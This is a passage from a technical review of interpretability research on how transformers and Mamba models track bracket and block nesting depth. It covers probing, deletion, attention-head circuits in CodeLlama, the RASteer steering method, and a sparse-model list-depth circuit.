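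An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful baseline, because a probe can partly read depth even from an untrained Pythia-1B.

### A retrained probe finds the depth again

Since a probe cannot show that a model uses what it reads, experimenters often follow it with a deletion. Jiang's main result concerns this step. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Train a probe for depth at one layer. Its weights define a direction in the residual stream, written as a vector w of length 1.
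2. While the model runs, remove the part of each activation h that lies along this direction: h′ = h − (h·w)w.
3. Measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Experimenters take a large fall as evidence that the model needs depth, and no fall as evidence that it does not.

Both conclusions depend on step 2 having removed the depth from the layer. Jiang tested this by training a new probe on h′. In the first layer of a four-layer transformer trained to report depth in Dyck(2, 10) strings, the original and new probes were both 100% accurate. In a Mamba model trained on parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), the original probe was 98.7% accurate and the new one was 98.8% accurate.

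A classifier for 11 depths has ten independent directions, and new probes still recovered their accuracy after Jiang deleted all ten. The wider test covered three tasks and five architectures, with four training runs of each combination. After Jiang deleted one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of these 60 runs.

Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a quantity y twice, as h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the direction it reads leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the second copy. If the later layers also read the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If they read the second copy, accuracy stays the same even though the model depends entirely on y. The experimenter therefore can't tell from either outcome whether the model needs y.

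Deleting depth directions from the small bracket models in the previous section did not reduce their accuracy. By Jiang's argument, a new probe would also have to fail to find depth after the deletion to show that the models can work without it.

To remove more of the information, Jiang used an existing method called iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance or it reaches a fixed limit. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions while the model ran, and again compared the effect with that of deleting an equal number of random directions. The table gives the results for models trained to report bracket depth, as a share of their accuracy above chance.

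| Model | Width of the residual stream | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer transformer | 128 | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Four-layer transformer | 128 | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 256 | 92% | 42% |
| Mamba-130M | 768 | 256 | 71% | 10% |

The first row is the most informative, because the random deletion there does little harm. Even the larger deletions left some depth information behind. A new probe still read the depth with 31% accuracy in the small transformer after 100 deletions and 42% in Pythia-160M after 256, compared with 9% by chance. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so depth information may remain in a form that such a probe can't detect.

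The iterative method and single deletions should differ most on parity. Single deletions lowered performance there by at most 4.9%, according to the paper's main text, while the iterative method lowered it by 78% to 97% in four of the five small architectures. However, an appendix gives average drops of 19% and 32% for single deletions in two of those architectures, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, though the refitting result does not depend on it.

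A model trained to output the depth is expected to fail when depth is deleted. A more informative test would delete depth in the same way from a model that writes code and check whether it still chooses the right closing brackets. Jiang reports no deletions on code. At Pythia's last layer, the probe read activations after the final normalisation step but the deletion acted before it, so the probe and the deletion applied to different vectors.

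The layer where a probe reads depth best may also be a poor place to test whether the model uses it. In the Pythia-160M models trained on bracket strings, the probe scored highest at the last layer (98.8%), but deleting a single direction did the most damage four layers earlier, with an average loss of 30%. Mamba-130M's probe reached 99.0% at the last layer, where the same deletion caused a loss of 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier. These losses varied widely between runs, and by Jiang's argument they measure only how sensitive a layer is to losing one direction.

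### Reading depth without extra training

Jiang also probed Pythia-1.4B and a Mamba model of the same size without training them any further, which avoids teaching them the answer. The inputs were bracket strings written in each model's own vocabulary, so this still doesn't test the models on code. The depth probe was most accurate at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia (73%) and layer 24 of 49 in Mamba (76%). A probe for the type of the bracket on top of the stack peaked at 86% in Pythia and 84% in Mamba, where guessing gives 50%. These numbers come from only two runs.

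Depth and bracket type need separate probes because a model's activations can encode one without the other. Jiang trained some four-layer transformers to output the depth of a string and others to output the type of the bracket on top of its stack, then probed both groups for the type. After the third layer, the probe's accuracy was 96% in the models trained on type and 54% in those trained on depth. The test strings were matched on bracket counts and on their last four tokens, so the probe could not infer the type from either.

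A model that outputs depth accurately may keep only a count in a form that probes can read. The difference did not reappear when Jiang compared 1.4-billion-parameter models that were each equally accurate on their own task. Probes identified the bracket type in those models with 84% to 87% accuracy.

### Syntax trees, scope and blocks

Most earlier probing of code models concerned the abstract syntax tree, which a compiler builds from a program. A function contains statements, a statement contains expressions, and so on down to single tokens. Brackets and blocks add levels to this tree, but so do other constructs. In `a + b * c`, the multiplication is one level deeper than the addition, even though the expression has no brackets. A probe that reads tree depth therefore does not necessarily read bracket depth or block depth.

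Karmakar and Robbes began this work with *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021), which showed that probes could predict simple properties such as the length of a program and the number of paths through it. Their *INSPECT* (2023) extended the work to 15 tasks and eight code models. BERT, which was trained on ordinary text, was competitive with the code models on some of these tasks, so a successful probe may reflect general skill with text more than anything learned from code.

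Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, studied something closer to nesting. They removed line breaks and comments from Java functions so that probes could not use layout to infer structure. One task was to predict the depth of the whole syntax tree from the average of all token vectors. The best probes were off by 0.8 to 0.9 levels on average. Because longer functions tend to have deeper trees, the paper also tested a regression on token count alone, and the pretrained models did better. Another task was to predict a token's path from the root of the tree, such as "first child, second child, first child". Probes on the encoders of PLBART and CodeT5, two models trained on code, had error rates of only 1% to 1.4%, but the task covered only the 15 most common paths.

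Their test of variable scope bears most directly on blocks. In Java, a variable declared inside curly brackets ceases to exist when the block closes:

`if (x == 0) { int y = x; } System.out.println(y);`

The final `y` is an error, but it would be correct if the print statement came before the `}`. Probes had to distinguish these cases using the vector for that `y`. Their error rate was 1.4% for CodeT5 and 4.2% for PLBART. The baseline, which always predicted that the variable existed, is a weak comparison. Checking for any `}` between the declaration and the use would solve this example without matching the `}` to its `{`. Examples with other complete blocks in between would distinguish this shortcut from bracket matching, because the variable still exists after those blocks close.

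Troshin and Chirkova also replaced parts of the code with a mask. Masking punctuation reduced performance the most on almost every task, while masking keywords such as `for` and `if` had little effect. With punctuation masked, PLBART performed about as well as BERT or worse. They masked brackets together with semicolons, commas and operators, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of brackets.

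Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried in *AST-Probe* to recover the whole syntax tree, because depth alone leaves most of it undescribed. Their probe projects each token's vector onto a small subspace, where the distances between neighbouring tokens must rank in the same order as the heights at which the tokens' paths meet in the tree. Further vectors supply the labels of the tree's nodes. The F1 score combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds.

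| Model, best layer for each language | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors of CodeBERT, before any layer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT, trained on code | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Jiang's experiment on Python lacks a baseline like the random network. The gap between that network and the code models is large, while the gap between RoBERTa and the code models is much smaller. JavaScript and Go mark blocks with curly brackets, so the probe does not depend on Python's indentation, but its scores cover every kind of node and do not measure how well it finds blocks in particular. The probe worked best on middle layers and with 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions.

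Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) also studied attention in *What Do They Capture?*. They measured the share of each head's strong links (weight above 0.3) that joined two tokens with the same parent in the tree, excluding links between neighbouring tokens. The share was 67% in one late CodeBERT head. A head could reach a high share by always attending a fixed number of tokens back, so they also measured how much each head's attention changed between programs. The attention of the head with the 67% share depended on the content.

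They also trained a probe to predict the distance between tokens in the tree. On Python, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true distances after the fifth layer of CodeBERT, compared with a baseline of 0.60 before any layer had run.

CodeBERT and its relatives read a whole snippet at once, so a token's vector can draw on closing brackets that come later. Models that process code from left to right can't use later tokens. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) studied two such models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*. Their probe for syntax-tree nodes did worst on the middle layers, where the representation changed least between programming languages. The models of 2022 showed the reverse pattern. Size, architecture and the probe's exact task all differ, so it is unclear which of them is responsible.

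There is little evidence on how models represent indentation level and block depth at each token. The studies above measure scope, paths, whole trees or distances, so they don't show whether a pretrained transformer has a variable that goes up when a block opens and down when it closes. Karpathy and colleagues found single cells that followed indentation in recurrent networks. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, could reveal an equivalent in transformers. A feature that fired only at depth 2, or more strongly at each deeper level, would be easy to test by intervention. The probing studies discussed here report no such feature, and Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, list sparse autoencoders among the next steps for their work on data types.

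### Separating depth from position and layout

A depth probe on real code may have learned a token's position or the layout around it. Code makes some of the necessary controls easier than bracket strings do. In a bracket string of fixed length, a greater depth requires more openers, whereas in code other tokens can fill the space:

`f(a), g(b`

`f(-a, g(b`

Both lines have eight symbols, two openers and the same last four symbols, but the depth at the end is 1 in the first line and 2 in the second. A probe that relies on the number of openers or on the last few symbols will give the same depth for both lines, and so will one that relies on position if the tokeniser splits both lines into the same number of tokens. Many such pairs, with different names and at different places in a file, would make a test set on which these shortcuts fail.

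The reverse test changes the code but not the depth at the end. Replacing `a` in `f(a, g(b` with `h(x)` adds an opening and a closing bracket and moves the rest of the line to the right, but the final depth is still 2. The output of a probe that reads depth should therefore stay the same.

Quoted brackets can make a running count of bracket characters differ from the true nesting depth. After `print(")"`, one bracket is still open, but the count is 0. Jiang's labels follow the count, so they can't be used to test whether a model ignores quoted brackets. With labels from a Python parser, the probe's errors just after quoted brackets would show whether it does.

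Block depth in Python poses a harder problem, because the indentation at the start of a line normally states the answer. A probe could do well by reading a copy of the last indentation. Python ignores indentation inside an open bracket, however, and this gives an experimenter some room:

```
def f(x):
    total = g(
  x,
            1)
```

The last three lines belong to the same block, but they begin with 4, 2 and 12 spaces. A probe for block depth should output the same value for all three, while a probe that copies the indentation should output different values.

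In Java or JavaScript, an experimenter can indent a whole program in a way that contradicts its curly brackets. Gorgone and Carcassi ran a similar test on data types by giving variables names that contradicted their types. They scored each probe by how far its accuracy exceeded that of an identical probe trained on random labels. With the misleading names, this margin fell from 84 to 61 points in CodeLlama-7B and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder, a smaller code model, for function arguments in Python code without type annotations. The probes had relied partly on the names, but most of the signal survived. The same test with misleading indentation would measure how much probes for block depth rely on indentation.

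## Closing parentheses in CodeLlama and six other models

The probing studies tested whether a model's activations contain the nesting depth. Two later studies looked for the components that raise the score of the closing token the model writes. Miller and colleagues examined CodeLlama-7b, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. Rai and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, then compared seven models and presented the results at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

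### Lines with up to twelve openers

Miller and colleagues wrote 168 prompts, each with a comment and an unfinished call to `print`. The argument nests constructors such as `str`, `list` and `set`, and the line contains 2 to 12 opening parentheses. The model has to supply the last closing token of the finished line. The tokeniser splits long runs of closing parentheses, so the prompt already contains any earlier closing tokens. For example, `print(list(list(tuple([2]))` has four opening parentheses and two closing ones, so the target is `))`, whereas counting only the opening parentheses would give four.

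| Closers in the target token | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 100% |
| 3 | 84 | 76.2% |
| 4 | 28 | 100% |

All 20 failures came from lines with nine to eleven openers, while the lines that needed `))))` had at most eight. The table therefore does not show that three closers are harder than four. The tokeniser determines which token each line ends in, so the experimenters could not vary depth and target token separately. They suggest that deeper lines make it harder to count the openers and closers and take the difference. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and lines with nine or more nested constructors are presumably also very rare in training text.

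### When the right token emerges

CodeLlama has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Under the logit lens, `))` typically enters the top ten tokens at layer 18 and ranks first at layer 25. When three or four closing parentheses are needed, the correct token ranks first only in the final layers. The model may still have computed the number much earlier, in a form the lens does not show.

The experimenters also measured how much each layer adds to the score of the correct token relative to the token with one fewer closing parenthesis. Layers 27 and 30 add the most when two closing parentheses are needed, layers 30 and 31 when three are needed, and layers 31 and 26 when four are needed. Attention contributes about as much as the MLPs, or more. The largest negative contributions for two and three closing parentheses come from MLPs.

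For two closers after nested `str` calls, these negative contributions occur at layers 28 and 30, at or next to the attention peaks at layers 27 and 30. This may be part of a wider pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that in five of seven major open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream. If CodeLlama's layers do this too, later layers cancel part of what a head adds, and the head's direct contribution overstates its effect on the output.

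### Two heads with similar attention and different outputs

Attention heads L30H0 (layer 30, head 0) and L27H24 (layer 27, head 24) contribute most when two closing parentheses are due. L30H0 also promotes the right token when three or four are due. L27H24 promotes `))` in every case, which helps when two are due but hurts when three or four are. Miller and colleagues call this "incorrect knowledge association" because the head attends to relevant tokens but promotes the wrong answer.

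The attention patterns of the two heads are similar, but the descriptions of them differ:

| Source | Description |
|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, abstract | Both heads keep track of how many parentheses have already closed |
| Miller and colleagues, main text | Both attend to function names up to the point where the parentheses have already closed |
| Miller and colleagues, caption to the attention maps | Both attend mostly to the innermost function call that is still open, which suggests that they track the unclosed ones |
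| Rai and colleagues | L30H0 attends mainly to the first function name that is still open |

These descriptions are not equivalent. In `print(str(str(str(str(1))`, two of the five calls are closed, so three more closing parentheses are needed. The innermost open call is the second `str`, which is the token the published attention map highlights for L27H24. The first open call from the left is `print`. The number of closed parentheses is not enough for the task, because the number still needed also depends on how many were opened.

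The most useful pattern is the one in the caption, where a head attends to the innermost open call. This locates the matching opener, as the second layer does in the small bracket models, and could also provide the depth. Everything that opened after this call has closed again, so the depth at the end of the line equals the depth just inside the call. If the residual stream at the second `str` already holds the number of calls around it (two, in this example), the head can copy that number and add one, which gives `)))`. Attention to `print` would be much less informative because every line begins with it.

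This would also explain how two heads with similar attention can have different outputs. Both would read the same position, but only L30H0 would pass on the number stored there. Neither study tested this. An experimenter could replace the activation at the attended `str` with that of a `str` at another depth and check whether L30H0 then favours a different token.

### Seven models and four templates

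Rai and colleagues used simpler prompts. Each begins with a comment such as `#print the string 454`, followed by one of four unfinished lines:

```
print(454
print(str(454
print(str(str(454
print(str(str(str(454
```

These lines need one, two, three and four closing parentheses. For each line, the experimenters varied only the number, from 100 to 999, to make 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts. The models range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

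| Model | 1 closer | 2 closers | 3 closers | 4 closers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Many of these scores are close to 0% or 100%, as expected when the prompts for each template differ only in three digits. The 150 test prompts are closer to one item repeated than to 150 separate items. GPT-2 XL's 0% on three closers shows that it ranks a wrong token above the correct one after this particular wording, not that it can never close three brackets. The smaller GPT-2 Medium gets 93%. CodeLlama's accuracy also varied with the prompts, from 87% on four closers here to 100% on the 28 four-closer prompts of the first study,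 some of which had more openers.

Merged tokens probably contribute to the errors, because the model has to get the number of closing brackets right in one prediction. If it wrote them one at a time, it would only have to determine after each one whether any bracket was still open. The model also has to give a high enough score to `))))`, which is presumably rarer in training text than `)`. Accuracy falls as the token gets longer, but so does the number of training examples at that depth, and neither study compared different tokenisers on the same task. Another test would be to add a single `)` to the prompt, as in `print(str(str(str(454)`, and see whether the model continues with `)))`, but this splits the run of brackets in a way that was rare in training.

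### Scoring heads and neurons one at a time

To find out why the models fail, Rai and colleagues used the logit lens to measure what every attention head, and a filtered set of MLP neurons, adds to the final token scores at the end of the prompt. A component gets a prompt right if it scores the correct closing token at least as high as any of the other three. It passes a sub-task (one, two, three or four closers) if it gets at least 70% of the training prompts right.

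| Model | Heads passing 1 sub-task | 2 | 3 | 4 | Neurons passing 1 sub-task | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 626 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 852 | 6 |
| Llama2-7b | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 391 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,893 | 2 |

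Most components that pass any sub-task pass only one. This is weak evidence of a mechanism, because a head that favours `))` on every prompt passes the two-closer sub-task without using any information about the brackets. Such fixed preferences should be more common than the table shows, since every head has to rank one of the four tokens first on every prompt. Yet only 34 of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads pass any sub-task, and it is unclear why. Most heads may have preferences so weak that they change with the digits, or the scoring may have involved a further condition.

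L30H0 in CodeLlama is the only component in any of the seven models that passes all four sub-tasks. It is right almost 100% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model, but the head's test is easier because it only has to rank the right token above three others, while the model has to choose it from the whole vocabulary. The four templates provide little more than four distinct items, so the better evidence for L30H0 comes from the first study, where it favoured the right token on prompts that also contained earlier closers.

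Head L30H16 in GPT-2 XL is a clearer example of a component that is right when its model is wrong. It passes the sub-tasks for one, two and three closing parentheses, although the model itself never gets the three-parenthesis sub-task right.

Several of CodeLlama's components also pass sub-tasks in Llama 2, the model it was trained from. In Llama 2, L30H0 passes for two and three closers and L27H24 for two. Training on code may have extended a tendency that L30H0 already had. Accuracy on four closers rose from 1% in Llama 2 to 87% in CodeLlama, but nobody has shown that the change in L30H0 caused the improvement.

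### A neuron that changes sign

MLP neurons are more restricted than heads, because each can only add a multiple m of its fixed vector v. Ignoring the final rescaling, a neuron's contribution to the score of token t is

m × (v · u_t)

where u_t is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. The products v · u_t never change. If m is positive, the neuron always favours the closing token with the largest product, and if m is negative, it always favours the one with the smallest. A neuron can therefore be right on at most two of the four sub-tasks, as the table above confirms.

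Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama (L19N11) raises different tokens depending on the sign of its coefficient. `)` is among the ten vocabulary tokens with the smallest products, and `)))` and `))))` are among the fifty with the largest. The average coefficient is −1.04 when one closer is due and 1.29 when four are due, so the neuron raises `)` in the first case and `))))` in the second. L19N11 passes the same two sub-tasks in Llama 2.

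A coefficient as low as −1.04 is possible because the Llama models compute it by multiplying two signals. GPT-2 and Pythia use a simpler function, GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, so their neurons' coefficients can be only slightly negative.

When L19N11 promotes `))))`, it also promotes `)))`, the most likely wrong answer. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, meaning that a component promotes the right token together with wrong ones. The model depends on the sum of many such contributions to separate the right token from the wrong ones.

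### Noisy promotion and what a perfect counter would score

To measure how common this is, the experimenters counted a token as promoted if a component gives it at least half the score of that component's highest-scoring token. For each closing token, they built a test set in which half the prompts need that token and the rest are split equally among the other three. Recall is how often a component promotes the token when a prompt needs it. Precision is the share of its promotions that are correct.

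Most heads and neurons had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models predict by adding up the outputs of many imprecise components.

The measure is harsh, though, and even a component that counts perfectly can do badly on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a component holds the exact number d of closers due and gives the token with t closers the score

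t·d − t²/2 = d²/2 − (t − d)²/2

The score is highest where t equals d, so the component always ranks the right token first.

| Closers due | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | **8** |

If no other token in the vocabulary scores higher, the component promotes three tokens when four closers are due, and all four tokens when three are due. Its recall is 100%, but its average precision is only about 64%, compared with 50% for a component that promotes every closing token on every prompt. The lack of high precision in the seven models is therefore compatible with an exact count. The only cause may be that `)))` and `))))` probably have similar unembedding vectors, so anything that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

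### RASteer

If the right information is present but outweighed, then strengthening the components that carry it should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues tested this with a method they call RASteer, for "rank and steer":

1. Sort the components by the number of sub-tasks they pass on the training prompts.
2. Within each group, sort them by how well they promote the right tokens. The best measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
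3. While the model runs, multiply the outputs of the top components by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on the development prompts.

The experimenters scaled the same components for all four sub-tasks and at every position in the text, because in practice nobody knows in advance where closing parentheses will be needed or how many.

Scaling five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to 100% on three closers, and scaling ten raised it from 0% to about 100% on four. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four closers. The experimenters could not explain this exception. GPT-2 Small has as many heads that pass the four-closer sub-task as GPT-2 Medium, and their promotion scores are similar. Scaling neurons instead had little or no effect in the smaller models, and scaling 60 neurons had no effect on GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three closers.

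These gains reflect more than a general push towards longer tokens, because accuracy on one and two closers stayed near 100%. The scaled heads must therefore distinguish the four templates from one another. However, they could use any difference between the templates to do this, and the test prompts used the same templates as the training prompts.

The experimenters also ranked heads by patching, a more conventional method, using a prompt with an additional opener as the source. In CodeLlama, keeping all the MLPs and only five heads, each at a single position, recovered 97% of the right token's score on three closers relative to the patched prompt. Four closers required 152 heads. The attention part of the computation may be fairly small, at least for three closers.

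Scaling the heads with the largest patching effects worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. The two methods chose partly different heads. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads could raise accuracy to about 100%, so the model has more than one way to reach the right answer.

Strengthening a head that matters for the task can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, scaling the top ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy on four closing parentheses. Also scaling five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt reduced accuracy to 4%. These five heads affect the output only through later components, and doubling their signal can easily disrupt the computation that follows.

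To check for side effects, the experimenters ran the steered models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. With 20 heads scaled, CodeLlama went from 30.5% to 29.9% and Pythia from 10.4% to 11.0%, a change of one problem in each case. Llama 2 went from 11.6% to 17.1%, a gain of nine problems. The improvement might come from better bracket matching, but the total scores do not show which kinds of errors disappeared. With up to 60 heads scaled, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

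RASteer also helped with arithmetic on two numbers from 0 to 500, though less. Scaling 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy from 14% to 35% on multiplication and from 20% to 35% on division. Llama3-8b, which already solved most problems, gained at most six points on any operation. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, so scaling a model's best heads does not fix every failure.

### A vote among narrow rules or a counter with a poor readout

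Two different mechanisms could produce these results. In the first, each component follows a narrow rule, such as "after three `str(` and a number, promote `))))`", and the model fails when too many rules promote the wrong token. In the second, the model keeps a count of open parentheses but converts it into tokens badly. Rai and colleagues favour an account close to the first, which fits well with the large number of components that pass one sub-task and the two separate sets of heads in Pythia.

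*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weight matrices into small parts and traces which of them contribute to the final `>` in `< u , v >`. The resulting graph has 158 parts, most of which seem to specialise in closing delimiters. Under one intervention, the model moved probability to other delimiters such as `)`, so it may represent whether a delimiter is open separately from its type. The large number of parts doesn't rule out a counter, since several parts can encode the same count.

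The invented counter above can reproduce the main findings. If other components lower the score of `))))` by 0.6 on every prompt because the token is rare, then `))))` gets 7.4 and `)))` gets 7.5 when four closers are due. The model fails on every such prompt even though its count is exact, but it still gets one, two and three closers right. This nearly matches Llama 2's accuracies of 100%, 100%, 100% and 1%. Multiplying the counter's output by 1.3 increases the right token's lead from 0.5 to 0.65, which overcomes the penalty of 0.6, so the model gets all four sub-tasks right. Both the accuracies and the success of steering are therefore consistent with either a vote or a counter.

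Studies of other counting tasks make it a serious possibility that the models count open parentheses correctly but use the count poorly when writing the closing ones. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven chat models how many items a bracketed list contained. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe still recovered the true number in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found that the directions that encode counts in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models are nearly at right angles to the output weights for digits, so the count hardly affects which digit the model writes. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, also recovered the correct count when models answered wrongly, and found that near the output, the representations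 of large counts are three to six times closer together than those of small counts.

The count in such models may not be exact, however. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear readout was off by more than half an item at most of the places tested, so rounding the readout would often give the wrong number. Beyond the largest count a model could handle reliably, the readout was exact no more than 11% of the time, and the early layers retained only a rough indication of size. A signal like this could produce failures at nine to eleven openers even if the readout had no fault.

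Strengthening the output is also less reliable in these tasks than in RASteer's bracket results. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP, which corrected 20% to 25% of the held-out errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in a Gemma model that made the same kind of mistake. In a wider test on Qwen, the same change corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. After Garcia retrained only the output weights for nine digits, Qwen3-8B counted named things correctly 61% of the time when it could answer only with a digit, but never when it could write freely. Adjusting the attention layers instead gave 83% accuracy in free writing, so the fault was not confined to the last step.

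Counting list items differs from bracket tracking because the model has to report the count as a digit and the count never goes down. Neither bracket study ran the equivalent experiment for brackets, which would probe for depth on prompts where the model chooses the wrong closing bracket.

The templates in the second study make the question harder still. They contain no closers, so the number due always equals the number of openers, and a component that counts occurrences of `str(` would get every prompt right. So would one that measures the distance from the start of the line to the number. Two lines with the same number of openers would separate these shortcuts from a true depth count:

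`print(str(1), str(2`

`print(str(str(2`

The first line needs two closing parentheses and the second needs three. A component that counts only opening parentheses would predict `)))` for both. In the first study's prompts, earlier closing parentheses always appear in a single run at the end of the line, so the prompts don't test whether the model can close a bracket, open another and still track the depth correctly.

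The scoring method can't show which component does the counting. A high score shows that L30H0 delivers the right answer to the output. But L30H0 is in the second-to-last layer, and the positions it attends to have already passed through 30 layers, so an earlier component may have done the counting. Finding that component requires tracing a circuit from the input onwards, as Ji and colleagues did in Pythia-1B.

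Both studies also test models only on closing round brackets. The first study's lines sometimes include a `[`, but the matching `]` is already in the prompt. A counter would be enough for all of these tasks, so even a complete explanation of L30H0 would not show how CodeLlama chooses between `)` and `]`.

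## Depth as an average in a sparse model of Python

Tracing a bracket computation forward from the input tokens is difficult in a model like CodeLlama, because almost all its weights are nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero. They traced how one of these models tracks the nesting of a Python list, from the opening brackets to the choice between `]` and `]]`. The circuit averages over the text, so they predicted two kinds of mistake, both of which the model makes.

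### Training with nearly all weights at zero

The models have roughly the architecture of GPT-2. Most have eight layers, a context of 256 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per position, which the team calls channels. After every training step, the training procedure keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can mix few unrelated signals, and such mixing is a large part of why ordinary networks are hard to interpret.

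The models were pretrained on 35 billion tokens of Python code that the team generated with two versions of GPT-4. Ten billion of those tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive. This training was much narrower than CodeLlama's.

To isolate circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. They defined a node as a single MLP neuron, a single number in a head's query, key or value, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with all other nodes frozen at their average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

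At equal loss on general Python code, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary dense models, which have almost no zero weights. In the reverse test, the team froze only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task dropped severely.

### From opening brackets to one closer or two

In the bracket task, the model must predict `]` after a flat list such as `values = [5, 3` and `]]` after a nested one such as `values = [[5, 3`. Gao and colleagues note that their tokeniser also has a single token for `],`. A row in the middle of a nested list normally ends with that token, so a plain `]` is unlikely to be correct inside a nested list.

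The circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which mark every position that holds an opener.
2. In layer 2, head 125 adds these three channels into one value. Its queries are close to zero and its keys are the same everywhere, so it gives equal weight to every token so far. It writes the resulting average to residual channel 1249, which the team labels "list depth".
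3. In layer 4, head 80 uses channel 1249 as its query and turns it into something close to a yes-or-no signal. Only inside nested lists does it write a positive value to channel 1079, which raises the score of `]]`.

The third step depends on an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for a head's attention but adds nothing to its output. Suppose for simplicity that all n tokens have the same attention score s, and that the sink has the score b. The share of attention that goes to the tokens is then

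n·e^s / (n·e^s + e^b)

When s is far below b, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. As s rises above b, the attention shifts to the tokens and the head writes at full strength. Because s grows with channel 1249, the head acts as a threshold on the average.

Gao and colleagues count 7 nodes and 4 edges in the simplified circuit, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. They also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without prompts written for the task.

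They left these parts out because they seemed to repeat or amplify signals that the circuit already has. Layer 3, for example, also writes to channel 1249, and its contribution correlates closely with layer 2's. Setting this contribution to zero raised the loss on general Python by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's output raised the loss by 0.0007. The same kind of replacement for the last MLP layer raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 for removing it. In both places, a rescaled copy avoids about four-fifths of the loss increase caused by removal, and the simplified description leaves out the rest of the effect.

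### What the average measures

If only openers contribute, channel 1249 is proportional to

number of `[` so far / number of tokens so far

At a fixed length, this average is twice as high for `[[` as for `[`, but it is not a reliable measure of depth across lengths. Two open brackets give 0.2 after 10 tokens but 0.02 after 100, which is lower than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives after 10.

The table shows an example with invented settings, in which the attention score is 50 times the average and the sink's score is 10. The head favours `]]` when the tokens get more than half the attention.

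| Text so far | `[` tokens | All tokens | Average | Attention on tokens | Correct closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 6% | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 91% | `]]` |
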